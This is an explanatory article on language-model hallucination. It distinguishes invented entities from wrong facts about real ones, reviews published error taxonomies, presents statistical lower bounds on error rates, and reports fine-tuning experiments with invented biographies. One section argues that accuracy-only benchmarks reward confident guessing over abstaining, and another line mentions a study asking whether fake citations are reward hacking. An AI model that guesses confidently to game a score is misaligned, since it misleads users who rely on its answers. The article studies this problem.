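# Fabrication and misremembering in language models: inventing things that do not exist versus getting real facts wrong

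## Inventing things and getting real things wrong

Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, sometimes give false answers in fluent and confident prose. Researchers usually call this hallucination, a word that covers at least two kinds of failure. A model may describe a book, person or court ruling that never existed, or it may give the wrong author or year for a real book. Most papers on the subject report a single error rate that doesn't separate the two, according to *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* (2026).

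Suppose someone asks a chatbot for Claude Shannon's best-known paper. The right answer is "A Mathematical Theory of Communication", the founding work of information theory, which appeared in the *Bell System Technical Journal* in 1948. The chatbot could go wrong in several ways (these answers are illustrations, not transcripts):

- "A Calculus of Switched Languages", 1951. No such paper exists.
- "Computing Machinery and Intelligence", 1950. The paper is real and famous, but Alan Turing wrote it.
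- "A Mathematical Theory of Communication", 1958. This is the right paper, ten years late.
- "Communication and Intelligence", by Claude Shannon and Alan Turing, *Mind*, volume 59, 1950. Both men are real, and so is the journal, whose volume 59 did come out in 1950 and contains Turing's paper. The joint article does not exist.

A *fabrication* is an output that presents a nonexistent person, work, case or event as real. "A Calculus of Switched Languages" and the joint article with Turing are both fabrications. The joint article is also a *chimera*, a fabrication whose parts (names, venues, dates, identifiers) are mostly real but do not belong together. A *distortion* is a false statement about something that does exist, such as a wrong date, author, role or outcome. Attributing Turing's paper to Shannon is a distortion, and so is dating the 1948 paper to 1958. Distortions often replace one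 real name with another of the same type. *An Empirical Analysis of Factual Errors in Human-Written Text* (2026) reports many such swaps among 245 false answers to a Japanese test of truthfulness, such as one former prime minister for another.

A *conflation* is a distortion that merges facts about two or more real things. For example, Shannon and Warren Weaver published a book called *The Mathematical Theory of Communication* in 1949, a year after Shannon's article. An answer that lists Weaver as co-author of the 1948 article conflates it with the book. Conflations and chimeras both consist of real pieces, but a reader can still find the 1948 article when Weaver is wrongly listed as its co-author, whereas the article by Shannon and Turing does not exist.

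A real output can fit either definition. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, asked three chatbots for the title of Adam Kalai's doctoral dissertation. GPT-4o gave "Boosting, Online Algorithms, and Other Topics in Machine Learning", from 2002. DeepSeek gave "Algebraic Methods in Interactive Machine Learning", from Harvard in 2005, and Llama gave "Efficient Algorithms for Learning and Playing Games", from MIT in 2007. All three titles and years are wrong; the dissertation dates from 2001. One could call each answer a distortion, because Kalai did write a dissertation and the answer gets its title wrong, or a fabrication, if no thesis has the title given. For written works, "fabrication" seems the more useful label, because people look works up by title and would find nothing under this one.

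### Where the answers come from

A language model consists of a very large set of numbers, its *parameters*, and a fixed procedure that uses them to assign a probability to every possible next *token* (a word or part of a word) in a text. In pretraining, developers run the model over an enormous body of text and repeatedly adjust the parameters to give the actual next token a higher probability. According to *A Survey on Hallucination in Large Language Models* (Huang, Yu and colleagues, 2023), the model learns grammar, facts about the world and some ability to reason at this stage. To turn it from a text predictor into an assistant, developers then train it on pairs of instructions and good responses, and after that on scores from a separate model that predicts which responses people prefer.

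A model stores a fact, such as the date of Shannon's paper, only in the sense that its parameters make the right continuation, "1948", likely after suitable words. To produce an answer, the software picks one token according to the probabilities, adds it to the text, and repeats the calculation. If the date appeared often in training, "1948" will probably get most of the probability. If it never appeared, the calculation still assigns probabilities to possible continuations, and the software can produce a year that looks just as definite. The token-by-token method is not necessarily the cause. Kalai and colleagues point out that human speakers also produce one word at a time, and their statistical argument covers any model that approximates a body of text, however it generates.

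A *closed-book question* is one that the model must answer from its parameters, without search or documents. The question about Kalai's dissertation was closed-book, since none of the chatbots searched the web. *Abstention* is when a model declines to answer or states that it does not know. Kalai and colleagues tried to encourage abstention by asking DeepSeek-V3 to give Kalai's birthday only if it knew the date. On three attempts the model gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, but his birthday is in the autumn. These errors are distortions because Kalai and his birthday are both real.

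### Whether the model had learned the right answer

Calling the birthday answers distortions doesn't explain why they were wrong. Perhaps no text in the training data gave the date, or perhaps some text did and the model failed to produce the date anyway. Simhi, Herzig and colleagues (2024) make this their main division in *Distinguishing Ignorance from Error in LLM Hallucinations*. They call a wrong answer an *error from ignorance* if the model never learned the right one, and an *error despite knowledge* if some test shows that the model has the right one. They argue that a model that lacks a fact should consult an outside source or abstain, while a better prompt or an intervention in the computation may be enough for a model that has it.

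Simhi and colleagues counted a model as knowing an answer if it gave that answer in all six attempts under a neutral prompt. In one of their examples, Mistral-7B, a small open model, met this standard by answering "Indian Ocean" when asked which ocean the Java Trench belongs to. It then answered "Pacific Ocean" when the prompt opened with an instruction to be factual and precise.

Putting this division across the one between fabrication and distortion gives four kinds of error.

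| | Error from ignorance | Error despite knowledge |
|---|---|---|
| **Fabrication** | A model whose training text never mentioned an obscure scholar's thesis supplies a title that no thesis carries. | A model that correctly names Shannon's 1948 paper in reply to a plain question adds "Communication and Intelligence" to a list of his works. |
| **Distortion** | A model whose training text never gave the founding date of a village school gives a wrong year for it. | Mistral-7B places the Java Trench in the Pacific after repeatedly placing it in the Indian Ocean. |

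Only the Java Trench answer is a recorded case. The others are there to show that each cell makes sense.

The table's two divisions are independent by definition, so whether an error is a fabrication or a distortion does not determine whether the model lacked the relevant knowledge or misremembered it, and vice versa. A model can invent a paper by an author whose real papers it could list correctly, and it can misdate an event whose date it never learned. In practice, fabrication might still occur with missing knowledge, and distortion with misremembering, more often than chance, but this would have to be measured.

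The text of a false answer reveals little about where it belongs in the table. Checking whether a paper exists can settle the row, but finding the column requires tests on the particular model that gave the answer, and Simhi and colleagues found that different models go wrong on different questions. They also treat knowledge as a spectrum, from no association between question and answer to a strong one, and study only the two ends. For example, DeepSeek-V3 gave three different dates in three attempts at Kalai's birthday, which suggests but does not prove that it had no firm association to draw on.

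If a question is about something that does not exist, the model cannot have learned the fact requested. For example, an imaginary animal has no real diet to learn. The relevant knowledge would be that the animal is imaginary, and the right response is to say so or to abstain.

Other researchers classify errors by different criteria. *HACK* (2025) sorts them by the model's knowledge and its certainty, and notes that some earlier taxonomies use properties of the factual information instead. *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* sorts them by whether a wrong answer persists when the question is reworded. It calls an error that persists "confabulation" and one that changes with the wording "semantic illusion". A fabricated paper could be either, depending on whether the model gives the same title when the question is reworded.

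### How published taxonomies draw the line

Early schemes for classifying hallucinations came from work on summarisation and similar tasks, where the model works from a source document. An *intrinsic* hallucination contradicts the source, and an *extrinsic* one adds something that cannot be confirmed from it. A chatbot answering a closed-book question has no source document, so Huang and colleagues added a class for errors about real-world facts and divided it into factual contradiction and factual fabrication. Their examples of contradiction are the claims that Thomas Edison invented the telephone (wrong person) and that he invented the light bulb (wrong relation, since he improved on earlier designs). Their example of fabrication is the claim that building the Eiffel Tower wiped out the "Parisian tiger", a species for which there is no evidence.

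The same answer credits the tower with starting the global green architecture movement. Huang and colleagues also classify this claim as factual fabrication, calling it an "overclaim", but under the definitions given above it is a distortion, because the tower and the movement both exist. Their survey therefore distinguishes statements that known facts contradict from statements that nobody can verify, which is similar to distinguishing distortion from fabrication but not identical.

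Xu, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *HAD*, built on this survey. HAD is a set of models that detect hallucinations, label them by type and correct them. The taxonomy behind it has 11 types, four of which concern facts about the world. Xu and colleagues place two under fact contradiction:

- A *factual recall error* is a single wrong fact, such as the answer "Barcelona" to a question about where Lionel Messi plays now.
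- A *factual inference error* involves several facts that the output misreads or mixes up, including confusion between people, periods or events. Many conflations would land here.

The other two come under fact fabrication:

- A *fabricated entity* is a new thing with no basis in reality. In their example, an answer explains turquoise tropical seas by the "Sapphire Lattice", an underwater network of crystals.
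- A *fictional attribution* is an invented claim about a real entity, including an invented quotation. In their example, Tsar Nicholas II negotiates in secret with the British government over a new form of monarchy in Eastern Europe.

The scheme distinguishes contradiction from fabrication by whether established knowledge directly refutes the statement. It has no separate category for chimeras, so "Communication and Intelligence" would count as a fabricated entity, just as a wholly invented title would.

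Xu and colleagues define a "recall error" as a failure to recall or access knowledge accurately, which seems to imply that the model has the knowledge. But their labelling criteria require only that the error affect one atomic fact and introduce nothing invented. GPT-4o wrote the errors in their data on instruction by altering correct outputs, so the errors did not arise from failed recall. Human annotators then checked and edited the test set. The label therefore describes the form of a false statement and can't be used to infer what any model had learned.

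*Fine-grained Hallucination Detection and Editing for Language Models* (Mishra, Asai and colleagues, 2024) comes closer to a test of existence. Its scheme classes an error as "invented" if annotators can verify that the core entity does not exist. Statements that web documents neither support nor contradict are "unverifiable", and unsupported opinions are "subjective". Mishra and colleagues separate error types because one reference is usually enough to correct a wrong entity, whereas confirming that an entity is invented requires searching several sources and finding nothing.

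Researchers lose much of this detail when they compare detectors across datasets. *Decision Models as Judges for Hallucination Detection* (Liu, Xue and colleagues, 2026) reduces the labels from both schemes to contradiction and fabrication, and counts invented, unverifiable and subjective statements as fabrication. Mishra and colleagues' example of a subjective error, the sentence that Messi is the best football player in the world, would therefore be in the same class as the Sapphire Lattice.

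Some classification schemes put mixtures of real facts in a separate category. Li, Yi and Chen (2025), in *Beyond Accuracy*, list "conflation of facts" alongside contradiction and fabrication, and Cossio (2025), in *A comprehensive taxonomy of hallucinations in Large Language Models*, has a heading for "amalgamated" hallucinations.

### An invented quotation from a real person

Suppose a chatbot credits Shannon with a remark he never made. Xu and colleagues would call this a fictional attribution and count it as fabrication. Liu and colleagues would also count it as fabrication, since their criterion explicitly includes invented quotations. Mishra and colleagues' class of invented errors does not fit, because Shannon existed. If no document settles whether he made the remark, "unverifiable" seems the natural label. Li and colleagues' misattribution class covers quotations credited to the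 wrong source, so it fits a real remark by somebody else better than an invented one.

*HalluTruthQA-4K* (Bekhouche, Bouchekif and colleagues, 2026) is a collection of 4,000 questions in Arabic with answers from a single model, Fanar-1-9B. It classifies an invented Qur'anic verse or hadith (a report of the Prophet's words or deeds) as a fabricated source. It classifies a statement credited to a scholar who does not support it as wrong source attribution, which belongs to a different main class, context inconsistency.

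Under the definitions used for the Shannon answers, a remark falsely attributed to Shannon without a source is a distortion, because it is a false statement about a real man. If the answer also cites a nonexistent interview or letter as the source, it contains a fabrication.

Such choices affect the published shares. Mishra and colleagues found that wrong entities made up 48.3% of the errors in answers from ChatGPT and two Llama 2 models, all from 2023, and invented statements 14.1%. Bekhouche and colleagues classified 58.9% of 2,419 erroneous passages as factual contradiction, 27.4% as context inconsistency and 11.1% as factual fabrication. Both results agree with the surveys by Huang and colleagues and in *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026), which call contradiction the most frequent type. But the percentages don't all measure the same thing. In Bekhouche and colleagues'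 Arabic data, a false attribution to a real scholar counts as context inconsistency, whereas HAD's rules could make it a fabrication. The shares also vary widely by subject. Fabrication reached 28.7% of the erroneous passages in geography, while context inconsistency accounted for 60.9% in questions on Islam.

Annotators using the same scheme on the same text also disagree more about an error's type than about whether there is an error. Mishra and colleagues' annotators agreed 75.1% of the time on whether a sentence contained an error and 60.3% on its exact type. Bekhouche and colleagues report agreement as Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance and equals 1 when agreement is perfect. Kappa was 0.92 for whether an answer contained an error, 0.86 for the error's main class and 0.80 for its detailed type. Wrong source attributions were among the labels that took the most careful judgement.

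## What statistical theory says about both kinds of error

Taxonomies classify false answers but don't explain why to expect them. Some theorists work out how many false answers should follow from the way developers train a model. In *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, Kalai and Vempala (2023) proved that a model that predicts text well must produce some kinds of false statement at a minimum rate, even if everything in its training text is true. Kalai and colleagues extended the proof to questions and abstentions in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, and also argued that benchmarks reward guessing. A revised version appeared in *Nature* as *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026).

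### Arbitrary facts and calibration

The proofs concern *arbitrary* facts, which no rule determines. *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data* (2026) gives the example that *The Shining* came out in 1977. A model has to see this fact in its training text to learn it. A *systematic* fact such as 17 < 124,398 follows from rules that a model can learn from other examples, and Kalai and Vempala find no statistical reason for errors about such facts.

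The proofs also assume that the model is at least roughly calibrated. A weather forecaster is *calibrated* if it rains on about 30% of the days for which she gives a 30% chance of rain. Kalai and Vempala apply this idea to generated statements, so if a model produces each statement in a group with a certain probability, those statements should on average appear in real text with that probability.

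Pretraining pushes a model towards calibration because it penalises low probabilities for the text that occurs. If a model put too much total probability on its most probable answers, scaling those probabilities down by the same factor would reduce the penalty, so training tends to remove the excess. Consistent with this, OpenAI found that GPT-4 was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions after pretraining and less so after reinforcement learning, though the proofs use a slightly different property.

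### A thousand birthdays

Suppose a model's training text contains 1,000 statements of someone's birthday. Many repeat the birthdays of famous people, but 200 are the text's only mention of that person's birthday. The *singleton rate*, the share of statements whose fact appears exactly once in training, is 200 out of 1,000, or 20%.

The singleton rate estimates how often a new birthday statement from the same source would be about someone absent from the training text. If we remove one of the 1,000 statements at random, there is a 20% chance that none of the other 999 gives that person's birthday, so the next statement should have roughly the same chance of being about someone new. Kalai and colleagues credit this estimate to Alan Turing.

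Now ask the model for birthdays in the same proportions as they occur in the text. About 20% of the questions will concern strangers. If the text always gives a date, a calibrated model spreads its probability evenly over the 365 dates for each stranger and is right once in 365 times. Its overall error rate comes to just under 20%. All these errors concern people missing from the training text, and the model could still have memorised the 200 birthdays that it met once. (Whether real models learn a fact from one mention is a matter for training experiments, such as those with invented biographies.)

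The formal result in the 2025 and 2026 papers is a lower bound that holds with at least 99% probability:

error rate ≥ *sr* − 2/|*E*| − (35 + 6 ln *N*)/√*N* − *δ*

- *sr* is the singleton rate.
- |*E*| is the number of wrong answers available for each question, which is 364 for birthdays. (If it varies, the formula uses the smallest.)
- *N* is the number of training examples. The term that contains it allows for chance in which examples the training text happens to include, and it shrinks as *N* grows.
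- *δ* measures miscalibration. Take all the answers to which the model gives a probability above 1/|*E*|. *δ* is the difference between how often the model produces one of these answers and how often real text contains one.

With *N* = 1,000, the term for chance is about 2.4, which makes the right-hand side negative, so only the informal argument supports the 20% figure in this small example. With 100 million birthday statements and the same singleton rate, the term falls to about 0.015, and a perfectly calibrated model must get at least 18% of the questions wrong. Kalai and colleagues also describe a calibrated model whose error rate under these conditions would be at most about 20%, so it is impossible to prove a much higher minimum.

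The bound from 2023 has a similar form but subtracts 300 times the ratio of true claims to false ones. For birthdays, this term is 300/364, or about 0.82, which is more than the singleton rate in the example. So the bound is informative only when false claims outnumber true ones by a much larger factor than they do for birthdays, as is the case with citations.

The later proof uses the model to classify statements as true or false. Half the test statements are true birthdays from the source, and half are random false ones. A statement is classified as true if the model gives it a probability above 1/364. For a stranger, the model gives every date a probability of 1/365, so the true statements about strangers, which make up 10% of the test, are classified as false. Kalai and colleagues show that the error rate in generating answers is at least about twice the error rate in classifying statements,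 which again gives 20%.

### What changes if the model may abstain

These results apply to a *base model*, which has only been pretrained. Kalai and Vempala warn against concluding that hallucination is inevitable, and the formula is consistent with a model that makes no errors. Suppose a model replies "I don't know" to every birthday question, although its training text always gives a date. It makes no errors, but its response never appears in the text, so *δ* equals 1 and the lower bound is negative. Kalai and colleagues give a more useful example, a system that looks up a fixed set of questions in a database, does sums with a calculator and otherwise abstains.

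Adding abstentions to the training text does not stop a base model from guessing. A calibrated model abstains about as often as the text does and guesses in the remaining cases. Later training has to move the model away from this pattern so that it abstains whenever it lacks the answer.

A system that abstains to avoid all false answers may have to sharply restrict the questions it answers, as *Hallucination, abstention, and computable inseparability* (2026) shows using the theory of what computers can and cannot compute. Losing calibration doesn't by itself make a model more truthful. *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models* (2026) found more hallucination after differentially private training, a method that limits the influence of any single training example, and linked the increase to miscalibration.

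### Why right-or-wrong grading rewards guessing

Even if later training can teach a model to abstain, chatbots still guess, and Kalai and colleagues blame benchmark scoring. Most benchmarks give one point for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong answer or an abstention, so a guess with any chance of being right has a higher expected score than "I don't know".

A penalty for errors can make abstaining the better choice. If a wrong answer loses *L* points, a model that is right with probability *p* scores an average of *p* − (1 − *p*)*L* points by answering and 0 by abstaining. Answering is therefore worthwhile only if *p* is greater than *L*/(1 + *L*). The table gives the expected score from answering.

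| Chance of being right | No penalty | Penalty of 1 | Penalty of 3 | Penalty of 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 365 (a stranger's birthday) | 0.003 | −0.99 | −2.99 | −8.97 |
| 60% | 0.60 | 0.20 | −0.60 | −3.00 |
| 80% | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.20 | −1.00 |
| 95% | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.50 |
| *Answer only if the chance exceeds* | *0%* | *50%* | *75%* | *90%* |

Kalai and colleagues examined ten widely used benchmarks and found that only one gave any credit for expressing uncertainty. They also compared two OpenAI models on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions. The model o4-mini answered nearly all of them and got more than three quarters wrong. GPT-5-mini abstained often and made far fewer errors, but its accuracy was slightly lower.

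In another experiment, they had four models from 2025 answer each SimpleQA question twice and abstain if the two answers were inconsistent. Under ordinary grading, this check reduced the accuracy of all four models. GPT-5, for example, fell from 0.49 to 0.42. They then stated the scoring rule in the question and applied the equivalent of a one-point penalty. Under this rule the check improved all four scores, and GPT-5 rose from 0.18 to 0.30. At penalties of 3 and 9, every model without the check scored worse than it would have by always abstaining.

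The experiment supports the claim that accuracy scores discourage developers from adopting a remedy. It doesn't show that such scores caused these models to guess, since nobody trained a comparison model under different scoring.

### Invented works and wrong birthdays in the same count

The errors in the birthday example are all distortions. Kalai and Vempala also discuss citations, where the false items are mostly papers that do not exist, so the errors are fabrications. The same mathematics applies to both because it divides plausible statements into true and false, regardless of whether a false statement is about something real.

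Horokh and Rizzo (2026) likewise count both kinds of error together in *Hallucinations and How to Mitigate Them*, their notes on one of Kalai's lectures at MIT. For example, Claude Sonnet 4 suggested that "PGGB" might stand for "Pacific Gas and Electric Company", a real company with different initials, or "Post Graduate Guidance Bureau", which does not exist.

In a corollary, Kalai and Vempala calculate a separate bound for each type of fact. Any difference between citations and birthdays would then depend mainly on how often the training text repeats each type. Few references should appear only once, because authors list their papers on web pages and CVs, and other papers cite them. Kalai and Vempala therefore see no statistical necessity for models to invent references, although invented references are among the best-known hallucinations. Their estimate of how many references appear only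 once is an informed guess, but if it is right, the bound leaves this kind of fabrication largely unexplained. They suggest that limited capacity may be responsible, because the model's parameters must hold much more than titles.

The bound more closely matches the division between ignorance and misremembering. It counts errors about facts absent from the training text. These errors come from ignorance, whether the model invents a paper or gives a wrong date. The bound fits questions about nonexistent things less well, because the later version of the bound assumes that every question has one correct answer.

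### Limits on storage

A model can also get a fact wrong after seeing it in training. Wang, Xu and Guo (2026), in *The Cost of Compression*, study a learner that must store the facts it observes in a fixed number of bits. Their lower bound on errors has one term for facts the learner never observed and another for facts it observed but could store only approximately.

Recording a birthday as one of 365 equally likely dates takes about 8.5 bits. If a learner has half that much memory per person, the standard formula for this kind of compression implies that even the best possible method gets about 39% of the dates wrong, although every date was in the training text. These errors are distortions, and more training text about other people would not reduce them and might use up memory. *Learning Rules, Memorizing Facts* (2026) adds that analyses of compression can explain why a model with limited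 capacity keeps common facts at the expense of rare ones.

Storage limits can produce fabrications too. In *Hallucination is a Consequence of Space-Optimality*, Guo and Li (2026) treat memorising facts as a membership test, which classifies claims as inside or outside a stored set. They show that when true claims are rare among plausible ones and memory is limited, the most efficient strategy is to give some false claims high confidence rather than to forget some facts or abstain. Such a false claim might be a wrong year or a nonexistent article.

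Guo and Li's work builds on the Bloom filter, a compact data structure for testing membership, which also shows how stored items can interfere with each other. The filter records each item by switching on a few positions in a shared row of bits, and it accepts any item whose positions are all on. It can therefore accept an item that nobody stored if other items have together switched on all of its positions. These false items need not resemble the real ones, because a Bloom filter assigns positions at random. If a neural network stores similar facts in overlapping ways, interference might instead make conflations and chimeras more likely, but their theorem does not establish that.

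If compression has erased a fact, the model no longer has it, so errors about that fact still count as errors from ignorance. Mistral-7B's answer about the Java Trench was an error despite knowledge. Neither the singleton bound nor a storage limit explains why a model that has stored a fact can produce it under one prompt but not another.

### One process for true and false answers

A sceptic could argue that the difference between fabrication and distortion depends only on facts outside the model. The software computes probabilities and picks tokens the same way whether the result is true or false. A calibrated model that guesses the birthdays of 365 strangers will get about one right, and nothing in the calculation distinguishes that answer from the wrong ones. Whether a paper exists is also a fact outside the model. If someone published "A Calculus of Switched Languages" tomorrow, a chatbot's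 claim that Shannon wrote it would change from a fabrication to a distortion without any change in the chatbot.

Kalai and Vempala raise a similar puzzle at the end of their paper. If a model generates a book title that nobody has ever written down, the title is a fabrication, but an inequality that nobody has written down can still be true. They reply that people know they can make up inequalities but not books, and that models may be able to represent this difference too. They cite studies in which researchers detected hallucinations from a model's internal state, its token probabilities or its answers to further questions.

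A single process can therefore still produce errors that respond differently to tests. For example, a guessed birthday should vary when someone repeats the question, whereas a wrong date that the model has stored firmly should recur. This test separates guesses from stored mistakes, but both are distortions. To find out whether nonexistence affects the model's behavior, researchers would have to compare invented things with real things about which the model has equally little information.

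*Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026) makes a similar comparison between questions about obscure but real items and unanswerable questions. The model is about equally poor at retrieving an answer in both cases, but the honest response differs. The aim is to separate inability from the incentive to guess, two causes that Kalai and colleagues name but do not test separately.

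## Training models on invented people

The statistical results depend on which facts a model saw in training and how often. This is very hard to check with text from the internet, because the same fact can appear in many different sentences. Some researchers therefore train models on biographies of people they have invented, so they know which facts the model has seen, how many times and in what wording. They can also ask the model about invented people they left out of the training text. Any wrong answer about these people must be an error from ignorance.

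In these experiments, the researchers invent the people and give each one a birthplace. If the model gives a different birthplace, its answer is a distortion rather than a fabrication.

### Facts that a model can recite but not recall

Allen-Zhu and Li (2023), in *Physics of Language Models*, designed the biographies that later researchers adapted. They generated 100,000 people, each with a unique full name and six attributes: date of birth, city of birth, university, subject of study, employer and place of work. A program wrote one sentence for each attribute, using one of about 50 templates. One biography starts "Anya Briar Forger was born on October 2, 1996" and goes on to describe her childhood in Princeton and her degree in communications. Varying the templates and sentence order allows about 11 trillion biographies per person, according to the formula in a later paper in the series,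 *Physics of Language Models* (2024).

Allen-Zhu and Li trained small models from scratch on all the biographies. They then *fine-tuned* the models (trained them further on a smaller set of examples) on questions and answers about half of the people, and tested them with closed-book questions about the other half. When each person had only one biography, with the sentences always in the same order, the models could reproduce the biographies almost perfectly but answered only 9.7% of the questions correctly. Accuracy was highest for birth dates, which always came straight after the name, at 33%. A larger model trained on each biography 1,350 times also failed. But when each person had five biographies with different wording and sentence order, accuracy rose to 96.6%.

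To find out why, Allen-Zhu and Li trained a simple classifier to predict a person's employer from the model's internal state at several points in the biography. When the model had trained on one biography per person, the classifier was right about 2% of the time until just before the employer's name. The model had apparently linked the employer to the preceding sentences rather than to the person. With five varied biographies per person, the classifier was right almost every time as soon as the person's name appeared.

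Models that saw only one biography of each person stored the facts, since they could reproduce them in the original passage, but they could not recall them to answer questions. The wrong answers were therefore errors despite knowledge, caused by the lack of variety in the training text. Repeating the same text more often did not fix them.

Zhang, Heinzerling and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Fact Recall in Language Models*, found a similar gap in three models of about 3 to 4 billion parameters already trained on ordinary text. They fine-tuned each model on biographies of 10,000 invented people and on questions about half of them. When the biographies and questions were mixed, the models' accuracy on questions about the other half was more than 38 percentage points higher than when the biographies came first and the questions afterwards, although the models stored the biographies successfully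 in both cases.

### The cost of a confident guess

In *How do language models learn facts?*, Zucchet, Bornschein and colleagues (2025) adapted the biographies to track a model's knowledge throughout training. Each invented person has a date of birth, birthplace, university, subject of study, employer and current location. The standard model has 44 million parameters, excluding token embeddings, and was trained on about 32 biographies for each of 64,000 people. Every sentence gives the person's name and the type of attribute before the attribute itself, so a model can predict the attribute reliably only if it knows the fact. For each person, the researchers reserved five of the 25 sentence templates per attribute for testing, so the model could not succeed by reciting a sentence from training.

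They measured knowledge by the model's *loss*, the negative natural logarithm of the probability it gives to the correct answer. Loss is measured in nats and is 0 when that probability is 1.

The people in the experiment attended 200 universities, all equally likely. A model that has learned the list but nothing about a particular person does best by giving each university a probability of 1/200, for a loss of ln 200, or about 5.3 nats. For the 800 birthplaces, the loss is about 6.7 nats. Zucchet and colleagues call the average loss over all six attributes the *no-knowledge baseline*.

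A confident guess about a stranger gives a higher loss than this. Suppose a model gives one university a probability of 90% and divides the remaining 10% evenly among the other 199. The favoured university is wrong 199 times out of 200, and each time the model has given the correct one a probability of only 1/1,990, so the loss is about 7.6 nats. The table compares several levels of confidence.

| Probability of the favoured university | Loss if it is correct | Average loss for a stranger |
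|---|---|---|
| 0.5% (no preference) | 5.3 | 5.3 |
| 50% | 0.7 | 6.0 |
| 90% | 0.1 | 7.6 |
| 99% | 0.01 | 9.8 |

The model has therefore learned something about individuals if its loss is below the baseline, but if its loss is above the baseline, it is assigning higher probability to particular answers without any basis.

### Confidence about strangers

Training went through three phases. The model first learned which attribute values occur and how often, and its loss quickly fell to the no-knowledge baseline. The loss then stayed there for a long time. In the last phase, the model began to link people to their attributes, and the loss fell below the baseline.

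The length of the middle phase was almost proportional to the number of people, so each person had to appear roughly the same number of times, however many people there were, before the model learned anything about individuals. One mention of a birthday would not be enough for a model this small and this early in training. Zucchet and colleagues found that the model develops its patterns of *attention* during the middle phase. Attention is the mechanism that passes information from one token to another, such as from a name to the place where the birthplace should follow. When they restarted training with attention patterns copied from a model that had passed the middle phase, that phase disappeared. It also became shorter when some people appeared more often than others.

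Zucchet and colleagues also tested the model on 16,000 people who were not in its training data. Shortly after the plateau, as the loss on people in its training data fell below the baseline, the loss on unseen people rose above it. The model had stopped spreading its probability over all the values and begun to favour particular wrong ones. Its accuracy on unseen people had not fallen, since it could only ever be right about them by chance. A chatbot would probably have given a wrong answer both before and after this change, but before it, the probabilities would have shown that the model was guessing.

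Even afterwards, the model on average gave its favoured token a lower probability for strangers than for familiar people, and it spread the remaining probability more widely. Features inside the model that respond to familiar names, which interpretability researchers look for, might explain this gap. Zucchet and colleagues conclude that errors about strangers are detectable to some extent. But they compared group averages, which do not show how often a confidence-based test would misjudge an individual answer.

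In the example of a thousand birthdays, a calibrated model spread its probability evenly for strangers, but Zucchet and colleagues' model did not. The two results are compatible because the strangers in their study never occur in the source of the training text. Training therefore never penalised overconfidence about them, and the singleton bound does not apply because it only covers questions from that source.

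### How learning new facts damages old ones

Zucchet and colleagues then fine-tuned the model on new people. Within a few hundred steps, it lost much of its knowledge of the original 64,000, before it had learned much about the new people. The loss grew with the number of new people. Mixing in biographies of the original people reduced the final loss but did not prevent the initial drop. When the researchers instead fine-tuned a model on people who had appeared only rarely in its original training, there was no such collapse, and accuracy on those people rose from about 50% to nearly 70%. The loss therefore seems to depend on the people being new, not on further training itself.

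Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024), in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, found similar damage with real facts. They fine-tuned PaLM 2-S, a Google model, on questions about people, places and works. Since they did not control its original training, they had to estimate what it knew. They asked the model each question with ten different sets of worked examples and collected 170 answers to each. They counted a fact as unknown if none of the answers was correct, which was the case for 36% of the questions. They divided the rest into three grades of knowledge.

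The model learned unknown facts much more slowly than it adapted to known ones. Stopping early, when accuracy on separate test questions peaked, avoided most of the harm because the model had not yet learned most of the unknown facts. With longer training it learned them all, and its test accuracy fell from 43.0% to 38.8% when half of the examples were unknown. Gekhman and colleagues summarise the relationship with a straight line:

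test accuracy (%) ≈ 36.9 + 7.3*k* − 8.3*u*

Here *k* is the share of the fine-tuning set made up of known examples the model has learned to answer, and *u* is the same share for unknown examples. Learning an unknown fact lowers accuracy by about as much as learning to answer a known one raises it. Many of the new errors were on facts the model had known well. In a run with only unknown examples, accuracy on the best-known facts fell from 95.6% at the early stopping point to 55.8% at the end.

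Dang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs*, used invented people to find out which new facts cause the most hallucination. Their dataset, Biography-Reasoning, gives each person a birth year, death year, subject of study and university. They first taught Qwen2.5-1.5B, an open model with 1.5 billion parameters, about some of these people, and then fine-tuned it on questions. In the comparison run, all the questions were about people from the first stage. In the other runs, the questions about one attribute, such as university, were about people the model had not been trained on.

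Accuracy on that attribute then fell by more than half, even for familiar people. Accuracy on the other three attributes fell much less, probably because the fine-tuning set still contained known examples of them. Accuracy on real facts from Wikidata fell more than it did on these three. A small number of unknown facts did considerable damage if they were the only examples of their attribute, but the same number did little when mixed with known facts. Dang and colleagues found that adding some known facts near the end of training repaired much of the damage.

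### Habit, lack of space or interference

Gekhman and colleagues suspected that training on unknown facts teaches a model the habit of giving answers it has no basis for. Alternatively, new facts might compete with old ones for limited space, or disturb the stored facts that most resemble them. In *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026) designed an experiment to distinguish between these three explanations.

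Researchers taught Qwen2.5-1.5B the countries of invented places. Some had names made from pieces of real ones, such as "Bergadena" from Bergamo and Pasadena, and the others had random identifiers such as "Loc_fcfb46ee". The number of new facts ranged from a thousand to a million, and the model learned all of them in every run. With a million name-like places, accuracy on real places whose countries the model had known before this training fell by 39 percentage points. With random identifiers, it never fell by more than 4 points.

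The result favours interference. Both kinds of name should have done similar harm if the model were learning a habit of baseless answers, and a million random identifiers should have done a great deal if it were running out of space. In a further test with 10,000 facts per condition, Kaplan and colleagues replaced one or two pieces of each name-like word with random ones. Forgetting rose steadily with the names' resemblance to real city names inside the model before fine-tuning, from 2.1 points for random identifiers to 3.8 and 7.2 for the partly random names and 10.3 for fully name-like places.

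Kaplan and colleagues explain this with a model of memory in which all facts share one store. Teaching the model that Bergadena is in Greece also changes the score it gives to Greece as the country of Milan:

change in Milan's score for Greece = step size × push towards Greece × similarity of "Bergadena" and "Milan"

Similarity here is measured between the two names' internal representations. The pushes from many new facts partly cancel, so the total disturbance grows with the square root of the product of the number of facts and their average squared similarity to Milan. The model still gives the correct country if that country's lead over the others is large enough.

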